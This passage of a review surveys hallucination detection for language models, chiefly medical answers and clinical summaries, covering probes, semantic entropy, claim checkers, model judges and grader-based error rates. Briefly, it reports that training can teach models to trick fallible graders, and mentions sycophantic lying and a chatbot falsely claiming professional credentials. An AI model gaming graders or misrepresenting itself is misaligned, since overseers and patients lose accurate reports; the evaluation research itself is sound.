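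(1 − ω) × token error + ω × entity error,

with ω rising from 0 to 1. Early in training, the probe learns from every token. By the end, it only has to find one suspicious token in each invented entity, while keeping all the scores low in a sound one.

The researchers tested the probes on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts kept out of the training data. The recall figures use a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the entities that were not hallucinated.

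| Detector on HealthBench | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.654 | 24% | 0.604 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.856 | 58% | 0.873 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.896 | 68% | 0.906 | 71% |

The adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a penalty that keeps its output close to the original.

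This is some of the best evidence that probes can work on medical text, and they outperform semantic entropy by a wide margin. But the test labels came from the same error-prone procedure as the training labels. At the chosen threshold, a long reply with 30 correct entities would receive about three false flags, and the best probe would still miss almost three in ten invented entities. In a separate test on short factual questions, the researchers made the model abstain whenever a token's score was too high. Abstaining enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for production use.

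Many falsehoods also contain no invented entity. The probes are well suited to detecting an invented name like "Anxiolyze-500", but a reply that is wrong about which condition a real drug treats may use only real names. The labelling procedure sometimes marked whole phrases in replies like this, so the probes may catch some of these errors, though the researchers did not design them to.

### Entropy and probes on medical questions

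Researchers can also train a probe without labelling answers as right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy. Training still requires several answers to each question, but afterwards the probe needs only one pass through the model. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats across answers, because semantic entropy misses them too.

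In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with this kind of probe and with a "correctness probe", which learns from labelled answers whether the model will be right. They tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical questions rewritten to require an open answer). For each model and collection, they kept 150 questions for the final test.

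They also fed semantic entropy and the correctness probe's output into a second logistic regression. Each cell below gives the AUROC for semantic entropy, the correctness probe and the two combined, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
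| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.884 on trivia to 0.688 on MedicalQA with Llama 3.2 3B, and by as much with Qwen3 4B. The correctness probe's score generally fell too, although with Gemma it was slightly higher on MedicalQA than on trivia. The semantic entropy probe averaged 0.745 on TriviaQA, 0.723 on BioASQ and 0.610 on MedicalQA. The models answered only 17% to 23% of the medical questions correctly, so the drop reflects the questions' difficulty as well as their subject. Still, a detector's trivia score would have been a very poor guide to how well it worked on health questions.

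The paper concludes that adding the correctness probe generally helps. This holds for the signals that need less compute, where the combination beat average token probability in 10 of 12 cases and the semantic entropy probe in 9. Compared with full semantic entropy, the combination had a higher AUROC in 5 cases and a lower one in 7, and its average on MedicalQA was slightly worse (0.691 against 0.702). With so few test questions, most of these differences could be due to chance.

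Many of Qwen's trivia answers, right and wrong alike, had a semantic entropy of zero, so entropy could not rank them. The correctness probe gave these answers different scores, and it often scored the wrong ones as riskier.

Phillips and colleagues also tested using these scores to decide whether a system should answer a question. They chose a threshold to keep errors below a target on one set of questions, then measured the error rate on another. For Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy-based scores could not bring errors down to 15% unless the system refused nearly everything, while the combined scores could. On MedicalQA, semantic entropy missed targets between 5% and 30% by an average of 41 percentage points. The calculation exaggerates the danger because it assigns a system that refuses every question its usual error rate, though such a system would hardly be useful.

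### Falsehood, or something that goes with it?

Both of the probes in that study read the activations just before the model begins its answer, so they cannot take into account what the answer says. At best, they estimate how likely the model is to fail on such a question, which is closer to measuring the question's difficulty than to detecting a false answer. That estimate is useful for deciding when to refuse, but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found that training the model itself to predict its failures works better. On mathematics, the trained models had an F1 score, averaged over the two possible verdicts, of 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.70 to 0.71 for a probe.

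A probe that reads the answer may also be detecting something other than falsehood. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. Their example is the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, so a model may answer "Chicago", using the same association that lets it correctly describe his real ties to the city. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and produces some plausible city.

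To separate these cases, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, they concluded that the answer relied on a learned association. A probe on Llama's last token scored 0.93 on errors that did not rely on such an association and 0.69 on errors that did. For Mistral, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63.

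This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because Llama's token probability scored only 0.49 on the association-driven errors. Internal signals may be the best available for such errors and still be weak. In Llama, association-driven errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. The study included no health questions, but popular health myths seem likely to behave the same way. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) likewise found that errors from misleading correlations are often confident, hard to detect by probing and persistent in larger models.

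Differences in wording could also explain high scores. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections. On HaluEval, a control that compared only the wording of the hallucinated and correct answers scored 0.98. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. One of Lee and colleagues' collections comes from the HaluEval family. Lee and colleagues showed that answer length could not explain their results, but acknowledge that other confounds remain possible.

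Some signal remained under these controls on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. With Llama 3.3 70B, two supervised probes scored 0.91, while the wording control scored 0.77. But the same probes scored only 0.55 and 0.57 on MedHallu, a medical collection, and slightly below 0.5 on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on supplied passages.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's poor scores on RAGTruth may have more to do with scarce data than with a missing signal. They used 500 examples for training and testing together, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 training answers, and their probes scored 0.879 to 0.894 on the same collection. The same could be true of MedHallu. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, though, because 500 examples were enough on HaluBench.

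### Carrying a probe over to new subjects

If probes detect falsehood itself, a probe trained on one subject should work on another. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this with classifiers that rely on a small set of individual neurons. Across five models and six domains, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 in a new one. None of the domains was medical. Some of the tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial sentences or finding flaws in computer code, were far from ordinary question answering, which makes this a severe test of transfer. Mistakes on those tasks are also not obviously hallucinations.

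The mean shift also changes with the material. Lee and colleagues found that its direction was similar in two halves of TruthfulQA, with a cosine of about 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Between different collections, the cosine was only about 0.12. Even after adapting to 500 examples from a new collection, a probe on Mistral averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 on familiar material. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that simply negating sentences reduced the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe to chance, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025).

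Others argue that poor transfer shows only that the training data was too narrow. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including sycophantic lying, so there was a shared direction that narrower training had not found.

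That is a good reply to the claim that no general signal exists, but anyone deploying a probe must know in advance which kinds of falsehood to include in its training. The gap on sycophancy matters for sensitive conversations because a distressed user may state a false belief and look for agreement. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long answers about many subjects, and these probes scored as well on unseen medical prompts as on their usual test prompts. Broad training therefore seems to carry over to medical facts, at least for invented entities.

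### Closed models

These methods require access to the model's internal activations. Companies that sell closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, give outsiders the generated text but not the activations, so independent researchers cannot probe these models directly.

A partial workaround is to have an open model read the closed model's answer and to probe the open model. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one open model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they scored another model's text. All their probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some correct statements. Rathmayr and colleagues designed their detector for this arrangement. The open model receives the source passages, the question and the finished answer, and the probe estimates whether the passages fail to support the answer. Asking the same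 open models for a verdict worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, though the researchers tried only one untuned prompt.

Their best probe scored 0.811 on answers from GPT-4 and 0.824 on answers from GPT-3.5, both closed models from 2023. Only about 10% of those answers contained hallucinations, and the probe's F1 was about 0.40 at the default threshold. On dialogues from another collection, a type of text the probe was not trained on, AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 depending on the reader model. The researchers make no claim about medicine. The method also needs passages to compare the answer with, which people asking a chatbot about their symptoms usually don't supply.

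## Can a source or a second model check each claim?

Uncertainty measures miss a falsehood that a model has learned well, and probes need access that the makers of closed models don't give. Checking an answer against an outside source avoids both problems, because the checker needs only the text of the answer, and a good source can be right where the model is wrong. But someone has to find the right source, and a program (usually another language model) has to read it correctly.

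### Five claims about ibuprofen

In a made-up example, a man tells a chatbot he has chronic kidney disease, and later in the conversation he asks what to take for a sore back. The chatbot replies: "Ibuprofen is a good choice for back pain. Adults can take up to 1,200 mg a day without a prescription. Unlike aspirin, it doesn't cause stomach bleeding. A 2021 trial found that it works faster than physiotherapy. You'll be back on your feet in no time."

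A claim checker first splits the reply into statements that can each be true or false. The sentence about stomach bleeding contains two, one about aspirin and one about ibuprofen. The checker also replaces "it" with "ibuprofen" so that every claim makes sense by itself. It then sets aside anything that no source could settle, such as the prediction at the end. For each remaining claim, it searches for evidence, compares the claim with it and assigns a label.

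| Claim | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves back pain | Treatment guidelines include it as an option | Supported |
| Adults can take up to 1,200 mg a day without a prescription | The packet gives the same limit | Supported |
| Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding | The packet carries a warning | Supported |
| Ibuprofen does not cause stomach bleeding | The packet carries a warning that it can | Contradicted |
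| A 2021 trial found that ibuprofen works faster than physiotherapy | No such trial turns up | Unsupported |

"Unsupported" means that the search settled nothing. The trial may be an invention, or it may be a real one that the search missed.

The last step is to combine the labels. Three of the five claims have support, so the reply scores 60%. Its error rate is 20% if only contradicted claims count as errors, and 40% if unsupported ones count too. A detector that has to return a yes or no would normally flag the whole reply because at least one claim failed. None of these numbers reflects how much harm each error could do, so a wrong publication year would lower the score as much as a wrong dose.

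### From biographies to web searches

The procedure became popular with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which scored biographies written by language models. It split each biography into short "atomic facts" and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% at the time. An automated version of the procedure came within two percentage points of the scores based on human labels. That is a good result for comparing models, but an accurate average can hide errors in individual labels. If a checker passes five false claims and rejects five true ones, the average is exactly right even though all ten labels are wrong.

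Wikipedia covers famous people much better than it covers drug interactions. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead. Its system, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), has a language model write a query for each claim, read the results and search again if needed before giving a verdict. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If those 100 were typical and every shared verdict was correct, SAFE would have been right about 93% of the time. The second assumption is generous, because a person and a model can make the same mistake.

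Scoring only the share of supported claims rewards a model for saying very little, so "Ask your pharmacist" would score better than almost any useful answer. Wei and colleagues therefore chose a number K of supported claims that a reader might want, and defined recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the answer. Their F1 score combines this recall with precision, the share of claims that are supported. With K set to 6, the ibuprofen reply has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.55. But this kind of recall counts supported claims whether or not they are the ones the reader needed. Three more supported claims about aspirin would raise the score even if the reply still told the man nothing about his kidneys.

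OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more recent checker and includes its full instructions. OpenAI o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, lists the claims in a response. Other copies of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten, using the original prompt and response. They may run up to three web searches per claim, and they label each one true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts as evidence. An answer with seven claims could need 21 searches, which is feasible when testing a model before release but a lot to do while somebody waits for a reply.

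Few of these systems have accuracy figures that separate missed errors from false alarms. Obeso and colleagues' web-search procedure for labelling entities is an exception, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. If a claim checker wrongly flagged 16% of sound claims, independently of each other, it would flag about 70% of sound answers with seven claims (1 − 0.84⁷). A company could lower that number by flagging only contradicted claims, or only serious ones, but it would then miss more inventions like the 2021 trial.

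### How each step can fail

The most dangerous sentence in the ibuprofen reply is the one that recommends ibuprofen, because drugs of this type can make kidney disease worse. The table doesn't show this problem because the splitting step removed the advice. The chatbot told a particular man that ibuprofen was a good choice, and the splitting step turned this into the general claim "Ibuprofen relieves back pain", which is true.

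Splitting a response into claims can also create errors. For example, "If your kidneys are healthy, ibuprofen is usually safe for a few days" is reasonable advice, but splitting can reduce it to "Ibuprofen is usually safe for a few days", which omits the condition. OpenAI instructs o3 not to count an error if the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the original response. This prevents some false alarms, but it can't recover a claim that the splitting step left out.

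o3 may leave some false statements off the list of claims to check. OpenAI tells it to list real-world facts about subjects related to the user's prompt. The reply about magnetic stimulation opens with "As a licensed mental health professional", which is a statement about the speaker, so o3 could easily leave it out.

The search step is less reliable for claims that have several correct answers. The limit of 1,200 mg a day applies to ibuprofen bought without a prescription. Doctors in the United States can prescribe up to 3,200 mg, so a checker that finds prescribing information first may mark the correct limit as contradicted. A checker may also mark a popular myth as supported. A search for the claim that asking about suicide plants the idea will find pages that repeat it as well as pages that correct it, and the checker has to choose which to rely on. An "unsure" label is appropriate when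 good sources conflict, but evaluators must then decide how to count the claim. If a checker labels 85 of 100 claims true, 5 false and 10 unsure, the error rate is 5% if the unsure claims count as true, 15% if they count as false and 5.6% if they are left out.

A citation can mislead a checker as well as a reader. Suppose the chatbot had linked its claim about physiotherapy to a real 2021 trial that compared ibuprofen with paracetamol. The link would work and the subject would be roughly right, so only someone who read the trial would notice that it had nothing to do with physiotherapy. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the cited sources failed to support about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search. The links that a checker supplies for its own verdicts can fail in the same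 way.

Even a perfect search would not have caught the error in the advice to the man with kidney disease, because the checker would have looked up the wrong claim. It needed to check "Ibuprofen is a good choice for back pain in someone with chronic kidney disease", which medical sources contradict. To write that claim, the splitting step must identify his kidney disease as relevant and include it from earlier in the conversation. People often mention such details in passing, many messages before the question they affect. A checker that reads only the latest question and answer can label every claim correctly and still pass advice that could put the man in hospital.

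### When the text to check against is supplied

Checking claims is easier when a model has summarised a patient's record or answered from a leaflet, because the source is already supplied. The checker only has to look for faithfulness errors, which are claims the supplied text doesn't support, so it needs only enough medical knowledge to understand that text.

The usual tool is an entailment model, a classifier that reads two pieces of text. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) explains that the source serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The classifier estimates the probability of each of three outcomes: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. These outcomes correspond closely to the labels supported, contradicted and unsupported.

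The record from earlier lists only an allergy to penicillin. If a summary reads "The patient is allergic to penicillin and sulfa drugs", an entailment model might give the whole sentence a low probability of entailment, which would be correct but wouldn't show which claim was unsupported. If the sentence is split into two claims, the penicillin claim might score 0.97 and the sulfa claim 0.04. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would pass the penicillin claim and flag the sulfa claim.

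Real records run to many pages, and older entailment models could process only a few paragraphs at once. A common solution is to compare each claim with every passage and keep the highest score. This works if a single passage contains all the support, but it can fail when a later note contradicts an earlier one. For example, one note might read "started metformin in March" and another "stopped all diabetes medication in June". A summary that lists metformin as a current drug may still get a high score, because the method keeps the score from the March note and discards the lower score from the June note.

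Entailment models can be small, which matters when a hospital wants to check thousands of summaries. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model to check claims against documents. Much of its training data was synthetic, written so that the model had to combine facts from several sentences. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result suggests that checking claims against a supplied text doesn't require the largest models.

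A person asking a chatbot about symptoms rarely supplies a text to check the answer against. A system can retrieve a passage and use it as the reference, but this brings back all the problems of searching.

### A language model as judge

A model judge can do the whole check in one step. Its prompt normally contains the user's question, the answer, a definition of hallucination and the verdict's format. It may also include a reference, such as a record or a doctor's answer. Without a reference, the judge relies on what it learned in training, unless it can search the web.

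Many prompts require a severity score from the judge model. Suppose a judge gives 0 to an answer with no error, 1 to an answer with a minor error, such as a wrong publication year, and 2 to an answer with an error that could change what the reader does, such as a wrong dose. Out of 100 answers, 78 score 0, 14 score 1 and 8 score 2. The hallucination rate is 22% with a threshold of 1 and 8% with a threshold of 2, even though the answers and scores are the same. A hallucination rate from a model judge therefore means little without the definition and threshold.

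A judge can use information that a list of separate claims leaves out. It may flag that the advice about ibuprofen conflicts with what the man said about his kidneys, or that no chatbot holds a professional licence. But its verdict can also depend on features of an answer that are unrelated to truth.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose the better of two answers, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude in 24%. They also padded answers that contained lists by adding reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers somewhat, though the researchers had too little data to be sure.

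These judges are more than three years old, and they were choosing the better answer rather than looking for false statements. Bias from the order of two answers doesn't affect a judge that reads one at a time. But a bias toward long, polished answers could matter a good deal, since hallucinations are usually well written. GPT-4's much better result on padding suggests that stronger models are less prone to this bias.

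Shared errors are harder to remove. Like the second model in SAC3, a judge may have learned the same myth as the model it grades, and may then mark a correct answer as false. Using a judge from another company does not reliably prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

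This also limits what a panel of judges can do. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right almost 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time and costs three times as much. Real panels fall in between. They are good at correcting a single judge's random mistakes, but if all three judges have learned the same myth, they will approve it unanimously, which is worse than a split verdict because it looks more convincing. Web access can provide the evidence to correct a judge's mistake, and is probably more useful than extra judges that rely on memory.

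Cherif tested six hallucination detection methods on 600 answers from four small models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including a model judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Reversing the scores would fix this in principle, but you need reliable labels to know that they should be reversed. The best method, which Cherif calls self-evaluation, had an AUROC of only 0.688. Hallucinations were also up to 37 times as common in one subject area as in another, so results pooled across subjects are difficult to interpret. The study is weak evidence about the best current judges, but it is a good reason to test a judge on the kind of answer it will grade.

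### What OpenAI's graders count

Companies now use model judges to measure how often their own products hallucinate. For GPT-5, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access look for minor and major factual errors in the answers. ChatGPT's models could also search the web in this test. OpenAI published these rates:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
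|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By these figures, gpt-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers, but fewer than one answer in twenty contained a major error. Most of its errors must have been minor, or several must have clustered in a few answers. A reader who saw only the 4.5% figure might overestimate or underestimate the problem. The newer models made slightly fewer correct claims per answer than the ones they replaced, but the difference is too small to explain the drop in errors.

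The table's reliability depends on the grader. OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the grader tended to be right that the claim contained an error. Wei and colleagues reported a similar result for SAFE. This makes sense because a person, unlike a model with a search engine, gets tired when checking dozens of dull claims.

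Still, people checked only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the 75% agreement doesn't account for errors that the grader failed to list. The 75% also seems inconsistent with the table. People and the grader disagreed about 25% of claims, but the grader found errors in at most 13% of any model's claims. If the checked claims were typical, at least 12% of them must be claims that people called wrong and the grader passed, which doesn't fit a grader that finds more errors than people do. The most likely explanation is that the checked claims were more doubtful than usual. If so, the grader's agreement with people on everyday claims could be well above 75%, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate its recall or false-alarm rate.

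On the public test prompts, o3 was both the grader and one of the models it graded. It found more than five times as many factual errors in its own answers as in those of gpt-5-thinking, so any bias towards its own answers was too weak to put it ahead. In its discussion of deception, OpenAI acknowledges that training can also teach models to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. That passage is about training in general and isn't evidence that this happened on this test, but it is a reason to keep the graders that reward a model during training separate from the ones that measure its hallucinations.

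The choice of prompts can change the result more than the choice of model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking without web access answered 40% wrongly, about nine times its error rate per claim in ordinary use. Short questions with a known answer are much easier to grade, since the judge only has to compare the reply with an answer key. The error rate on them also depends heavily on how often a model declines to answer. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini and its predecessor, o4-mini, answered similar shares correctly (22% and 24%), but gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% wrongly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

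*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages and answered "unsure" to 55.2%. It answered the remaining third or so correctly. Whether this is a good result depends on what the user would have done with a wrong answer. For a question about medication, "unsure" is usually better than a wrong answer.

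OpenAI's tests have since become harder. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to that model's system card from August, describes three sets of prompts. The first has prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations with a lot of factual content. The second comes from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The third, called "high stakes", has difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A grader with web access again looked for errors, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error.

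GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% fewer on the others. These are relative changes, so a 60% fall could take an error rate from 10% to 4% or from 50% to 20%. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such difficult prompts don't reflect ordinary use. The high-stakes result combines medicine, law and finance, so the improvement on medical prompts alone could be larger or smaller.

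An imperfect grader can still compare two models fairly. If it wrongly flags a similar share of sound claims from both, it adds about the same amount to each error rate, so the measured percentage fall is smaller than the real one. But if the grader shares the new model's remaining errors and so misses them, the measured fall can be larger than the real one. A 60% fall makes some real improvement very likely, though its exact size is uncertain. OpenAI's August account of its hallucination tests includes no new figure for how often the grader agreed with people. The 75% from a year earlier is only a rough guide, because the prompts and the models being graded had both changed.

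OpenAI narrowed the test for its next generation of models. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, tests for hallucination only on conversations that users had flagged, and again gives no rate of agreement with people. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the error that the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially at settings where the model reasons very little before answering. In October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from OpenAI, also listed this as the only hallucination test.

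The repeated-error measure is a sensible addition because it checks for a specific error that someone has already identified. But many errors vary from one answer to the next, so even the model that made a flagged error might not repeat it. If many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison favours Astra. In August, Sol improved by about the same amount on flagged conversations as on the other two sets, which suggests that this effect was small then, but it can't be checked this way with a single set of prompts.

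Users also have to notice an error before they can flag it. Someone who knows the right dose may flag a chatbot's mistake. The man with kidney disease would probably take the ibuprofen without flagging the advice, so his conversation would never enter the test.

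## How well does detection work on medical answers and records?

Detectors seem to do better when they have a patient's record to compare the text with, as a hospital does when it checks a discharge summary. Someone checking a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen first has to find the evidence and work out which facts about the user matter. In both settings, detectors look for false or unsupported statements, but much of the serious harm in medical advice comes from what an answer leaves out.

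### Checking a summary against the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's notes, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The model splits both the summary and the notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, the system retrieves up to 50 related statements from the notes. The model then labels the summary statement "supported", "not supported" (the notes contradict it or support only part of it) or "not addressed" (the notes don't mention it).

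In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had put a breathing tube into a 77-year-old man. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but the nurses' notes showed that the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". A tired doctor could easily miss an error like this because only the stated reason is wrong.

To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement and the majority decided, with more doctors settling the cases where all three differed. These are the results for summaries that a language model had written:

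| | Whole sentences | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians agree with each other | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| VeriFact agrees with the clinicians' combined verdict | 92.7% | 88.8% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts against a record. The table doesn't quite support this, because it compares clinicians with each other but compares VeriFact with the clinicians' combined verdict. When two clinicians disagree, either may be wrong, whereas the combined verdict has already removed many individual mistakes. Suppose there were only two labels, and each clinician matched the combined verdict with probability q, independently of the others. Two clinicians would then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement of 84.7% implies a q of about 0.92, and 88.5% implies about 0.94. On this rough calculation, VeriFact is level with a typical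 clinician on sentences and about five points behind on single claims. That is still a good result for an open model from 2024 with no special medical training.

The clinicians agreed much less often about errors. Among statements that at least one of them had labelled "not supported", two clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. This is about the rate expected if three clinicians always split two against one, since only one of the three possible pairs would agree. The figure is low partly because it covers only statements with at least one objection, but it also means that the clinicians were rarely unanimous that a statement lacked support. A detector's recall on these statements therefore depends heavily on whose labels are treated as correct.

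Overall agreement can hide poor recall, since most statements in a model's summary are sound. In the summary of the man with septic shock, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 statements "supported". If those labels were right, a checker that approved every statement would have been right on 90% of them.

VeriFact did worse on summaries that doctors had written, where agreement on single claims was 79.2% even with the two negative labels merged into one. This was partly because doctors use information that isn't in the notes, such as conversations at the bedside. For the same reason, VeriFact might flag a correction that a doctor makes to a model's draft from memory. It also treats everything in the record as true, including old mistakes, and doesn't check for omissions.

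Splitting sentences also caused some errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had found no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

### How often summaries go wrong

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports Asgari and colleagues' count of errors in model-written notes, the largest such count. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

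A hallucination rate per sentence looks much smaller than a rate per note. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about a quarter of such notes will contain at least one. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 notes that software had drafted from recorded visits. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%. In 5.3% of the notes, an error could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it.

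Stanford University (2026) piloted model-written summaries in daily hospital work and reports that they were safe and that doctors who used the tool had lower burnout scores. Doctors gave feedback on 100 of the drafts and noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They thought one draft was likely to cause moderate harm if left unedited, and none was likely to cause severe harm. These results are encouraging, but the sample may contain too few bad drafts, because doctors commented on 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they didn't. The 2% hallucination rate also depends on a narrow definition. Many researchers would count the inaccuracies as hallucinations, which would raise the rate to at least 20%.

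Fabrications may be less common than other hallucinations but more dangerous. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a hospital in Japan, classified 19 hallucinations. The ten major ones were five of the six fabrications and five of the twelve errors of context. These numbers are small, so the difference is only suggestive.

Detection is also difficult because people disagree about whether a model's inferences are hallucinations. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a model summarised calls about patients with heart attacks. One caller mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the model added hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. Raters labelled such additions hallucinations because nobody had said them on the call, although they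 didn't report them as inaccurate. The model also sometimes recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A checker that compares summaries with the calls could flag both kinds of addition, but the drug error is much more urgent because the next doctor might withhold the drug, believing the patient had already received it.

Inference is a particular problem in psychiatry, where notes often describe what someone feels or intends. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* reports 134 errors in 20 notes that a model had rewritten for patients. Speculation made up 41% of the errors and appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. The researchers warn against treating these counts as general rates. Still, a patient who found a guess about their state of mind in their notes would probably take it for their psychiatrist's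 opinion.

### Answers with no record behind them

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested probes on MedHallu, a 2025 benchmark for detectors of medical hallucinations. The probes did little better than guessing, though they had little training data. A detector that uses only the text did considerably better, but on a different set of answers.

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) divided detection among seven checkers, each a copy of OpenAI's o3 with its own instructions. The checkers look for false medical facts, bad citations, faulty reasoning, distortion of what the user said, unsafe advice, ignored instructions and any other inaccuracies. Another model, GPT-4o, always runs the fact and safety checkers, runs others if they seem relevant to the answer, and combines their findings into a verdict.

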